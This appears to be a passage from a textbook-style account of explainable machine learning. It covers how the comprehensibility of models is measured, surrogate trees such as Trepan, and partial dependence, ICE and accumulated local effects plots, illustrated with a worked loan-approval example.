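Comprehensibility depends on whether a particular person can understand and use a model or an explanation, so the most direct way to measure it is to test people, but researchers rarely do this. In August 2018, Guidotti and colleagues concluded that no work had seriously tried to quantify how comprehensible an explanation is to humans. They considered such a measure fundamental and said it would have to account for the reader's expertise and available time. Their conclusion was a little harsh, since their own survey cites a 2011 experiment that scored and timed people as they used different kinds of model. Another group had also, in May 2018, published a definition of comprehensibility that experimenters can apply.

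### From Michalski's postulate to Michie's criteria

That definition grew out of Michalski's 1983 postulate, which required a learning program's results to resemble an expert's description. As Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote it, the postulate also required each component to be comprehensible as a single "chunk" of information that a person can put directly into natural language. It describes a good result but does not include a test for one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that because comprehensibility is hard to quantify, researchers usually evaluate the model's complexity instead.

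Donald Michie wanted evidence from people. According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), Michie believed that the brain's limited capacity for computation and storage leaves a "human window" of comprehension. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for learning systems:

- *Weak*: the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- *Strong*: the system also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
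- *Ultra-strong*: the system also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who have studied only the training data.

The lender's model meets the weak criterion if its predictions of repayment improve with more loan records. It meets the strong criterion if it also outputs its formula. It meets the ultra-strong criterion only if loan officers who have read the formula predict repayment better than officers who have only read the loan records. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends the ultra-strong criterion as a central objective for AI systems that do research, and notes that different scientists may need different explanations.

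Nobody had shown that a system met this criterion until Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned it into an experiment. They took school reading tests as their model, in which children read a text and then answer questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as follows:

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S, after briefly studying P and without seeing it again, use P to classify new cases

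Suppose three loan officers read the lender's three-level decision tree, then classify the eight kinds of applicant from memory. If their answers match the tree's on eight, six and six kinds, its comprehensibility for these officers is 20/24, or about 83 per cent. The calculation is the same as for fidelity, with a person in place of the surrogate. The result applies only to the population tested, and applicants might do worse.

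Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the program that a system M learns from them. The system meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who have studied the program are more accurate than people who have studied only the examples, that is, if C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Muggleton and colleagues tested comprehensibility on 43 cognitive-science undergraduates who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. The students had to find a rule with the same structure as "grandparent", but it was set in an invented branch of chemistry so that they couldn't use what they knew about families. One group of 22 tried to work out the rule from examples and took a seven-question test. They then saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and took a second test with equivalent questions. The other 21 did an unrelated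 task first, then saw the rules and took only the second test.

Only one of the 22 found the correct rule, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw the learned rules and 5.24 afterwards. The group that saw the rules without first looking for them averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24. Practice may explain part of the first group's gain, since no group took the test twice without seeing the rules, but it cannot explain the 4.33 average of students who took the test only once. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply some rules they could not have found themselves, but it does not show that applicants without training in logic could do the same.

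A follow-up found that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) define the explanatory effect of a learned program as the accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on it, minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. If the result is negative, the explanation was harmful. They first tested university students, school pupils and online workers on noughts and crosses, but found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources.

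The main experiment with this "Island Game" divided 58 online workers with middling initial scores into two equal groups. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more with the correct answers, and then faced rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. During training, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the learned rules. This group did better afterwards than the other on positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028). The explanations brought no benefit for one-move wins, and the group's performance on three-move wins fell after seeing them (p = 0.005).

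Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", a more precise version of Michie's idea. A learned program harms people if it is too complex for them to learn, and it does not help them if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. The three-move strategy had seven clauses, more than participants could describe, while the one-move rule saved them no effort. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used written answers from the same series of experiments to estimate how many clauses people can learn, so the results do not independently test that limit. A second sample, of nine students, was too small to settle the matter. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps the idea of a cognitive window and examines whether teaching concepts in a better order can help people use earlier rules to learn each new one.

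### Size as a proxy

Most researchers measure the model's complexity instead of testing how well people understand it. Guidotti and colleagues list the usual measures: the depth of a decision tree, the number of conditions in a rule or rule set, and the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. These are quick to compute, and an algorithm can minimize them during training, which would be hard to do with the results of a user test. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also includes an explanation's file size in bytes, on the assumption that simpler explanations compress better.

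The lender's model shows one limit of these measures. Its decision tree has a depth of three, and its formula has four non-zero weights besides the constant. Both make the same eight decisions, but we cannot tell which is easier to use by comparing three with four. A person can follow the tree without arithmetic, while the formula shows how close an applicant came to approval. Guidotti and colleagues concede that when two forms of a model are equivalent, which one seems more complex can depend heavily on the reader.

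Alex Freitas raised more objections in a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*. Size describes a model's syntax but not its meaning, so a tree that uses income and one that uses "feature 17" can receive the same score. Users may also distrust a model because it is too simple. And the total length of an ordered list of rules does not show how much of it a person has to read for a given case. One remedy is to average the number of conditions checked per case. In the lender's tree, the four applicants without a steady income require one condition each, the two with a steady income and a long history require two, and the remaining two require three. The average is 14/8, or 1.75 conditions, although the tree has a depth of three. Guidotti and colleagues object that this measures a model's explanations rather than the complexity of the model itself, but the average may be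 more useful to an applicant.

An earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues provides some evidence about size. They gave 78 students four short logic programs that defined family relations under the meaningless name "p", and asked seven questions about each. Defining "great-grandparent" took eight rules, or three with the helper concept "parent", which also had a meaningless name. This reduction raised scores in only one of the experiment's conditions, where the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The definition of "ancestor" never took more than four rules, but it refers to itself, and students found it the hardest. Their average score was about 4.2 out of 7, against 6.2 for "great-grandparent".

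These results suggest that what a reader must do to apply a rule can matter more than the rule's length. They are not conclusive, because scores for "great-grandparent" were already near the maximum, and "ancestor" always came last, when students may have been tired. Students also saw the program again when the questions began, so the test measured how well they could apply it more than how well they remembered it.

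A model's size can still help measure its comprehensibility. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues wrote that several surveys had found simple complexity metrics to be a poor guide to the comprehensibility of classification trees. But when Piltaver and colleagues later timed people using such trees to classify and explain cases, they found a clear relationship between complexity and comprehensibility. Size is probably most useful for comparing two models of the same type whose features are equally meaningful to the reader.

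### Why people may prefer a longer rule

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility from justifiability and plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible because it is easy to apply, but it would not be plausible to a meteorologist.

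Earlier studies had found that people sometimes prefer larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision-tree algorithm as too short. The experts preferred a method that listed the weight of every attribute for and against a diagnosis. In a 2011 study, 100 students rated larger models as more understandable for data about labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know, but preferred smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Both studies recorded people's opinions of the models and did not test how well people could use them.

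Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They made 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule, usually with similar accuracy and coverage. Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada stated which rule seemed more plausible, and gave 1,002 judgments in total. The researchers measured the relationship between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people prefer longer rules:

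| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Kendall's τ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | yes |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | yes |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | no |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | no |

People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects. This casts doubt on the DFKI catalogue's claim that compact explanations are generally more plausible, at least for rules like these. However, the strongest result comes from only ten pairs, and the analysis treats every judgment as a separate data point even when many people judged the same pair.

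Some participants may have misread "and". A rule about European capitals and Olympic host cities applies only to cities that are both, but a reader might think it covers either kind. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra screening questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of life (τ = −0.03) and shrank for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). Misreading may explain part of the preference, but the screening also changed who took part. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for quality of life, and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms.

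In another experiment, 40 participants saw how often each film rule was correct and how many films it covered. They preferred rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. In one pair, the first rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the second about 29 of 55 (53 per cent). The difference of one percentage point means almost nothing when the second rule covers so few films, but people who look only at the percentages would choose that rule.

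If applicants react in the same way, a lender could make a refusal more convincing by adding reasons that played no part in it. A letter that mentioned the applicant's age and postcode as well as their debt might seem more thorough, although the formula contains neither age nor postcode. The longer letter would then get higher ratings for plausibility. Asking applicants to predict the model's decisions would be more likely to expose the false reasons.

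### Predicting the model, deciding better and trusting more

Studies that conclude that an explanation "helps" may have measured different outcomes. An explanation can make people better at predicting what the model will do, better at making the decision themselves, or more willing to trust the model. These outcomes can conflict when the model is wrong. The lender's model made one mistake in the test set, refusing a borrower who in fact repaid. A loan officer who understands the model would predict that refusal, but the right decision is to approve the loan, and an officer who trusts the model would refuse it. This conflict could not arise in the chemistry experiment because the learned rules were correct, so students who applied them properly also got the right answers.

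The format of a model affects how well people can use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked people to solve problems with models in different formats, and recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the resulting class, did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and most participants also found them easiest to use. Larger models led to more errors, slower answers and less confidence, although this pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the study did not report whether participants already knew anything about the subject of the data, and that such knowledge might have made the larger models easier to use.

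In a 2016 study that Muggleton and colleagues describe, people answered questions about a set of independent rules faster and more accurately than questions about an ordered list of rules. When they described the classes in their own words, they were also three times as accurate with the independent rules. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does, so readers have to keep the earlier rules in mind.

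In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The experiments separately measured how well people could predict a model's output, how much they trusted it and whether they detected its errors. In the first experiment, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made nearly identical predictions, so only the presentation differed.

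Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely than others did. When the model made large errors on unusual apartments, people who saw its weights were worse at noticing and correcting them than people who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. This is a problem for anyone who wants interpretable models mainly so that users can catch errors. But the participants were not property experts, and a specialist with time to study the weights might do better.

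Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, describes the goal of much of this research as "complementary team performance", in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. This requires people to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), with models about as accurate as the participants. People and models together did better than either alone. Explanations did not increase the gain, but they made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

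Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reached a similar result in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the system explained its outputs made no significant difference. The meta-analysis pooled many tasks and kinds of explanation, so a particular explanation may still help with a particular task. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they used weaker systems than today's. If a system is much more accurate than its user, the user may gain most by following it, and an explanation can then do little to improve the decision.

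The evidence that explanations increase trust is stronger. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In the husky experiment, the explanation was useful because it made students trust a bad classifier less, but it would have counted as a failure if success had been measured by higher trust.

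## Imitating the whole model with a tree or a set of rules

Nobody can learn to predict a large neural network's decisions by reading its weights, so researchers have trained small trees or sets of rules as global surrogates for the whole black box, for people to read instead.

The best-known method of this kind is Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik designed for neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Guidotti and colleagues credit it as the first method to approximate a neural network with a single tree. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), tests the method more widely and explains that the name stands for "Trees parroting networks".

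### How Trepan grows a tree

Algorithms that learn a decision tree directly from data run short of cases. Every split divides the data, so the questions near the bottom may rest on a handful of examples. A trained network removes this limit because it will classify any case, including an invented one. Trepan uses the network in five steps:

1. *Label the data.* Trepan runs every training case through the network and uses the network's output as the correct class, even where the network is wrong.
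2. *Choose a node to expand.* The tree starts as a single leaf. For each unfinished leaf n, Trepan calculates reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at n, and fidelity is calculated on those cases alone. It expands the leaf with the highest value, where it has most agreement to gain.
3. *Draw extra cases.* If too few training cases arrive at the node (fewer than 1,000 in the 1996 paper), Trepan invents more. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeps to the answers that lead to this node, and queries the network for the class.
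4. *Pick the split.* Trepan finds the single question that best separates the classes. It then tries to improve on it by adding conditions to form an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. *Stop.* A node stays a leaf if Trepan is 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the cases there belong to one class. Growth also ends when the tree reaches a size set by the user, which was 15 questions in the paper.

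Suppose that the lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common and that every split is a single question. The lender refuses five kinds, so the tree starts as one leaf that predicts refusal for everyone, with a fidelity of 5/8. Craven's thesis compares splits by information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the decision that a split removes. A question about steady income removes 0.55 bits, and a question about credit history or debt removes only 0.05, so the first split is on income.

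The lender refuses everyone without a steady income, so that branch needs no further splits. Half the cases go down the other branch, where predicting approval is right for three of the four kinds of applicant. Its priority is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.125. If the user stops Trepan here, the surrogate is the rule "approve if income is steady". Its fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent, and its one error is the applicant who has a steady income but is refused. If Trepan also splits on credit history and then debt, it produces the three-level tree, which matches all eight decisions.

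### The results of 1996

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four data sets with between 13 and 64 features. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, to recognize two kinds of region in bacterial DNA (promoters and protein-coding regions), and to tell the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison they trained ordinary trees on the same data with C4.5, a standard algorithm. The figures are averages over several divisions of the data into training and test sets:

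| Data set | Cases | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: Trepan | Fidelity: Trepan | Questions: C4.5 | Questions: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

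On every data set, the trees Trepan built by copying a good network were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data alone. The difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters data set. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well Trepan would work on a modern model.

The claim that the trees are comprehensible has weaker support. Craven and Shavlik measured only the trees' size, and nobody asked doctors to read or use them. Counting questions also makes Trepan's trees look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n question can contain many conditions. On the heart data, Trepan's 11.8 questions contained 20.8 conditions, compared with 17.5 for C4.5.

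### Querying the model or reading its internals

Trepan only queries the network, so it is model-agnostic. Researchers also call such methods pedagogical. Decompositional methods instead turn the model's internals into rules. Both kinds are forms of rule extraction, even when they produce a tree, because each path through a tree is an if-then rule.

Someone who has the lender's formula can extract rules from it without querying the model. An applicant with a steady income and a long credit history scores 0.9 without debt and 0.7 with it, so the lender approves in either case. An applicant with a steady income and no debt scores at least 0.5, which is also enough. Without a steady income, the score never exceeds 0.3, which is too low. Two rules therefore cover every approval: steady income and long history, or steady income and no debt. The refused applicant meets neither. These rules are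 certain to hold, whereas a method that relied on queries would have to try all eight kinds of applicant to provide the same certainty.

Towell and Shavlik published an early decompositional method for neural networks in 1993. As Craven describes it, the method groups similar weights leading into a unit and treats them as equal. Suppose a unit switches on when the weights of its active inputs sum to more than 9, and the weights are 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.1. If all four count as 4, any three active inputs sum to 12 and switch the unit on, while any two sum to only 8, so the rule is "at least 3 of these 4". The method produces such rules for every unit and then combines them into rules for the whole network.

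Access to the weights also makes it easier to search for rules. With n yes-or-no features, there are 3ⁿ possible rules whose conditions are joined by "and", because a rule can require a feature, forbid it or leave it out. For 20 features, that is about 3.5 billion rules. The sign of a weight shows whether an input raises or lowers a unit's activation, so a rule for that unit can only use the feature in that direction or leave it out. This reduces the number of rules to 2ⁿ, or about a million for 20 features.

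The disadvantage of these methods is that they depend on how the network works. Most assume that each hidden unit is either on or off, but Craven points out that trained units often take values in between. A network may also spread one idea over many units, so that a reader can't make sense of the rules for a single unit. The number of rules also grows with the number of units. (Craven calls these methods "local" because they treat one unit at a time, not because they explain a single decision.) Decompositional methods have also worked for other models. Guidotti and colleagues describe inTrees, a 2014 method that takes rules from the trees of a forest, prunes them and selects the simplest and best supported.

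### What an average leaves out

Fidelity is an average over cases, so two surrogates with the same fidelity can be wrong about different people. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady income and also a long credit history, no debt, or both. The surrogate "approve if income is steady" agrees with the lender on seven of the eight kinds of applicant. It is wrong only about those who have a steady income but also a short history and debt. A tree with one m-of-n question, which predicts approval for anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions, also agrees on seven. It is wrong only about those who have a long history and no debt but no steady income, whom the lender refuses. The fidelity score gives no reason to choose between the two surrogates.

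The average also depends on who applies. If only 2 per cent of applicants have a steady income, a debt and no long history, the income rule has a fidelity of 98 per cent even though it is wrong about every applicant in that group.

Disagreements between a tree and the network it imitates matter more in some applications than in others. Craven applied Trepan to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree and the network agreed on whether the rate would rise or fall on only about 80 per cent of days, yet trading on the tree's predictions would have produced a profit curve close to the network's. According to Craven, the tree had trouble mainly where the network predicted hardly any change. Such errors matter little to a trader, who adds up gains and losses over many days, but a loan applicant who misses the threshold by 0.01 is refused the whole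 loan.

### Larger trees

The obvious remedy is a larger tree. *ReasonX* reports how much this helps for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, on census data where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000:

| Maximum depth of surrogate | Fidelity | Average conditions in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.1% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 3.15 |
| 5 | 94.8% | 4.17 |

Increasing the tree's depth from three to five raises the maximum number of leaves from eight to 32 and improves fidelity by 2.7 percentage points. An applicant following the path to a single decision has about one more condition to read, but an auditor reading the whole tree may have four times as many rules. The fidelity of depth-three trees also varies widely with the data, ranging from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent across five data sets about income and credit.

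A larger tree sometimes barely improves fidelity. In Craven's tests, fidelity kept rising with tree size on an English word-pronunciation task, but it soon levelled off on the promoter task. The networks for that task gave weight to many of the 57 features, and a tree small enough to read cannot use them all. On the exchange-rate data, the first split brought fidelity to nearly 80 per cent and later splits added almost nothing.

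Other methods grow the tree and then prune it. DecText, which Boz published in 2002, generates random cases and works up from the bottom of the tree. It tries replacing each question with a leaf and keeps the smaller tree if its fidelity is higher. A 2013 method that Guidotti and colleagues describe trains a tree on a very large artificial data set labelled by a random forest, then cuts it to a depth of 6 to 11. Pruning can remove questions that contribute nothing, but below a certain size, every further cut reduces the tree's fidelity to the original model.

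### Unstable trees and unrealistic cases

Small changes in the training data can change a tree's structure. In the loan example, credit history and debt are equally informative after the split on income, so a single extra applicant can determine which comes next. The lender's formula puts neither first. Both possible trees make the same eight decisions, but in one, debt matters only for applicants without a long credit history, while in the other, a long history can make up for debt.

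*ReasonX* gives a milder example with real data. Two trees of depth three, trained on different halves of the census data, gave almost the same rules, but the threshold for capital gains was $5,095.50 in one and $5,119 in the other. The two trees could therefore give different predictions for someone with gains of $5,100. One remedy is to test whether a split is really better than the alternatives, as Single-Tree Approximation (2016) does for random forests. With unlimited queries, a surrogate can generate enough cases to choose between most splits that are nearly equal, but not to break an exact tie like the lender's.

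Trepan draws each feature separately when it invents extra cases to query the network, so some of them can be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Part of the tree then describes how the network treats these impossible cases. In Craven's experiments, invented cases clearly improved fidelity on three of six data sets and made little difference on two. On the sixth, which concerned faults in telephone lines, they reduced fidelity from more than 95 per cent to 89.3 per cent. Many of the features in that data set depend on each other, and Trepan's invented cases did not preserve those dependencies.

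Craven recommends better models of how the data arise. Trepan already does this to some extent by re-estimating the distributions at each node from the cases that reach it, but this did not visibly improve fidelity. Drawing values uniformly, regardless of how common they are, was worse than Trepan's usual method on three data sets and worst of all on the telephone data.

Unrealistic cases can, however, expose a surrogate like the rule about company pensions, which matches the lender's decisions only because everyone with a steady income, and nobody else, has such a pension. If Trepan invents applicants with a pension but no steady income, the lender's refusals show that its decisions depend on income, not the pension. A user therefore has to choose between a surrogate that matches the black box on the people who actually apply and one that helps to separate features that always occur together.

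### Equal outputs and different reasons

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity need not be faithful. The three-level tree, for example, has no scores, so it treats an applicant who barely reaches 0.5 the same as one with 0.9. Nothing in the tree corresponds to the interaction between income and credit history either.

*ReasonX* compares explanations of the same prediction made by two models. One is a tree trained on the census data, and the other is XGBoost, represented by a surrogate tree. Both models assign a certain person to the higher income class. Both trees use capital gains, but the first also uses age and the second also uses education. The paper treats this as a difference between the models themselves, but the evidence does not establish that, because the rule about education belongs to the surrogate. XGBoost might also use age in a way that a tree of depth three is too small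 to represent.

More queries and larger trees only partly solve this problem. They can rule out a feature that makes no difference to the output, as in the pension example, but not a different calculation that always gives the same result. A decompositional method gets closer to the model's actual calculation because its rules start from the model's weights, as long as its simplifying assumptions hold. A lender who needs certainty could also use the small tree itself to make the decisions.

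### Putting questions to a surrogate

Most surrogates give the user a fixed tree to read. *ReasonX* adds a declarative query language, in which users state the conditions an answer must meet and the program searches for one. The tool translates each path of a tree into a set of linear inequalities. Users add their own, such as a limit on age, and a constraint solver works out which paths remain possible. The answer also consists of inequalities, so users can include it in the next query.

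With the lender's three-level tree, a loan officer could ask about everyone who has a steady income and a debt, without specifying their credit history. Two paths remain, one to approval for people with a long history and one to refusal for the rest. A query can also cover two trees at once, which offers some protection against instability. For the two halves of the census data, the tool found the conditions under which both trees would change their prediction for a given person.

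The tool can also estimate fidelity separately for the group described in a query, which addresses the weakness of average fidelity. For example, the surrogate "approve if income is steady" correctly predicts approval for 75 per cent of the kinds of applicant with a steady income, but for only 50 per cent of those who also have a debt, and for none of those who have a debt and no long history. The tool draws 10,000 points from the region that the query describes and counts how often the black box and the surrogate give the same prediction. It draws the points uniformly, so they again include unrealistic cases, and it gives no estimate if the query does not specify a feature such as occupation.

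Users can also demand a minimum level of confidence, but some people will then receive no answer. On the census data, with a surrogate of depth three and a minimum of 80 per cent, the tool returned a rule for 81 of 100 people, and the rules matched the black box's behaviour 96.4 per cent of the time on average. Raising the minimum to 95 per cent increased this to 97.9 per cent but left 30 people without a rule. Giving no reason is better than giving a false one, though it would not satisfy an applicant with a right to an explanation. The paper leaves tests with users to future work, so it is still unknown whether loan officers could write such queries or would understand the answers.

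## Showing how the output changes when an input changes

An analyst who only wants to know how the lender treats steady income can change that one feature, query the model again and compare the scores, without needing a surrogate for the whole model. Half of the methods that Guidotti and colleagues list under model inspection study how the output responds to the inputs in roughly this way. Most of the others use activation maximization, which works on neural networks.

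### Average curves and individual curves

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. It shows a model's average output for each value v of one feature:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, rᵢ)

N is the number of cases, and rᵢ stands for all the other features of case i. The analyst overwrites the chosen feature with v in every case, runs all the cases through the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values of v gives a curve.

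Suppose the lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The average score is 0.15 if the analyst sets steady income to 0 for everyone, and 0.60 if they set it to 1. The average rises by 0.45, but no individual applicant's score would rise by that amount.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ). They called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the lender's case there are four different ones:

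| Other features | Score without steady income | Score with steady income | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, no debt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Short history, debt | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Long history, no debt | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Long history, debt | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The refused applicant, in the second row, has a steady income but a score of 0.3, below the approval threshold of 0.5. Someone who saw only the partial dependence plot might conclude that a steady income is enough for approval, because the average of 0.60 is above the threshold. The unequal rises also show that income interacts with credit history. Debt has no interactions in this model, so all its curves fall by 0.2 and run parallel.

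An average can hide an effect almost entirely. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which a feature raised the outcome steeply for about half and lowered it equally steeply for the rest, depending on a third variable. They trained a tree ensemble on these data. The model's partial dependence plot, which averages the curves for individual cases, was nearly flat, but those curves formed a cross.

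Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version in a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston. On average, the age of the homes in a district made little difference to the predicted price. To compare the individual curves, they shifted them to start from zero. Some rose and others fell, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Predictions tended to rise with age in districts whose homes had many rooms and to fall in the others.

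*VINE* (2019), which presents a tool for visualizing interactions, points out that ICE plots become cluttered when there are many cases, because the curves cover each other. It adds that ICE plots keep the other weaknesses of partial dependence.

### Applicants who cannot exist

The most serious of these weaknesses is that, when features are correlated, changing one and leaving the others alone can create cases that never occur. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be unreliable.

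Suppose another lender's model uses age and years in work. For realistic applicants, the score is 0.2 plus 0.01 for each year in work, and age makes no difference. The training data contained nobody who started work before age 15, and for such people the model happens to output 0.9. The analyst has four applicants, aged 25, 35, 45 and 55, who have worked for 5, 15, 25 and 35 years.

To calculate partial dependence at age 25, the analyst sets everyone's age to 25. The applicant with 35 years in work would then have started ten years before birth. Only one of the four altered applicants is realistic, and the average is (0.25 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.74. The full plot uses 16 combinations of age and years in work, six of which are unrealistic:

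| Age | Partial dependence | Average score of real applicants of this age | True effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.25 | none |
| 35 | 0.60 | 0.35 | none |
| 45 | 0.49 | 0.45 | none |
| 55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | none |

The partial dependence plot wrongly makes the lender seem to penalize older applicants. Averaging the scores of real applicants at each age avoids using impossible applicants, but it wrongly makes the lender seem to favor older ones. Older applicants score higher because they have worked longer, and this method treats the difference as an effect of age.

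### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a method that avoids both mistakes by making only small changes to each case. It calculates accumulated local effects (ALE) in four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals, with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper end of the interval and again at the lower end, and take the difference.
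3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v, then subtract a constant so that the effect averages zero over all cases.

If interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and contains nₖ cases, the formula is

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

where the outer sum covers the intervals up to v and the inner sum covers the cases in interval k.

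With ten-year intervals, the analyst changes the 25-year-old's age only to 20 and 30. At both ages the applicant has five years in work and a score of 0.25, so the difference is zero. It is also zero for the other three applicants, so the ALE curve is correctly flat. Years in work cannot distort the result because they are the same for both scores in each subtraction.

Apley tested ALE on 200 cases with two strongly correlated features, where the true outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree trained on these data, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, while partial dependence was far too high at low values of x₁. Apley also trained 50 neural networks, each on new data with some noise. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

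ALE is also faster. It needs two model outputs per case, regardless of the number of intervals, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for every value on the plot. On census data about 30,162 people, an ALE plot for one feature took about 9 seconds, and a partial dependence plot with 100 values took about 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical, so correlation does not always distort partial dependence, but an analyst can't be sure of this without comparing the two methods. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) still uses ALE, dividing each continuous feature into 20 intervals to plot its effect on predicted risk.

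An ALE curve is still an average, so it hides interactions as partial dependence does. Each interval may also contain different people, so the curve does not show how the prediction would change for one person whose age rose from 25 to 55. ALE also relies on small steps to keep altered cases close to real ones, but the first lender's steady-income feature can only change in a single step from 0 to 1.

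ALE plots can show the interaction between two features, but these plots are easy to misread because they leave out each feature's separate effect. In Apley's census example, the interaction plot fell by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their working week went from 35 to 80 hours, but their predicted log-odds of a high income rose by about 0.6 once the separate effect of hours was added.

When correlated features interact strongly, the meaning of a single feature's effect may be unclear. For a model that multiplies two standardized features with correlation ρ, partial dependence shows no effect for x₁, while ALE shows the curve ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley considers neither result clearly more meaningful and advises looking at both features together.

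### Permutation importance

A curve shows the direction of an effect, but an analyst with hundreds of features may first want to rank them. Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance for this purpose in 2001, originally for random forests. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

importance = (1/N) × Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

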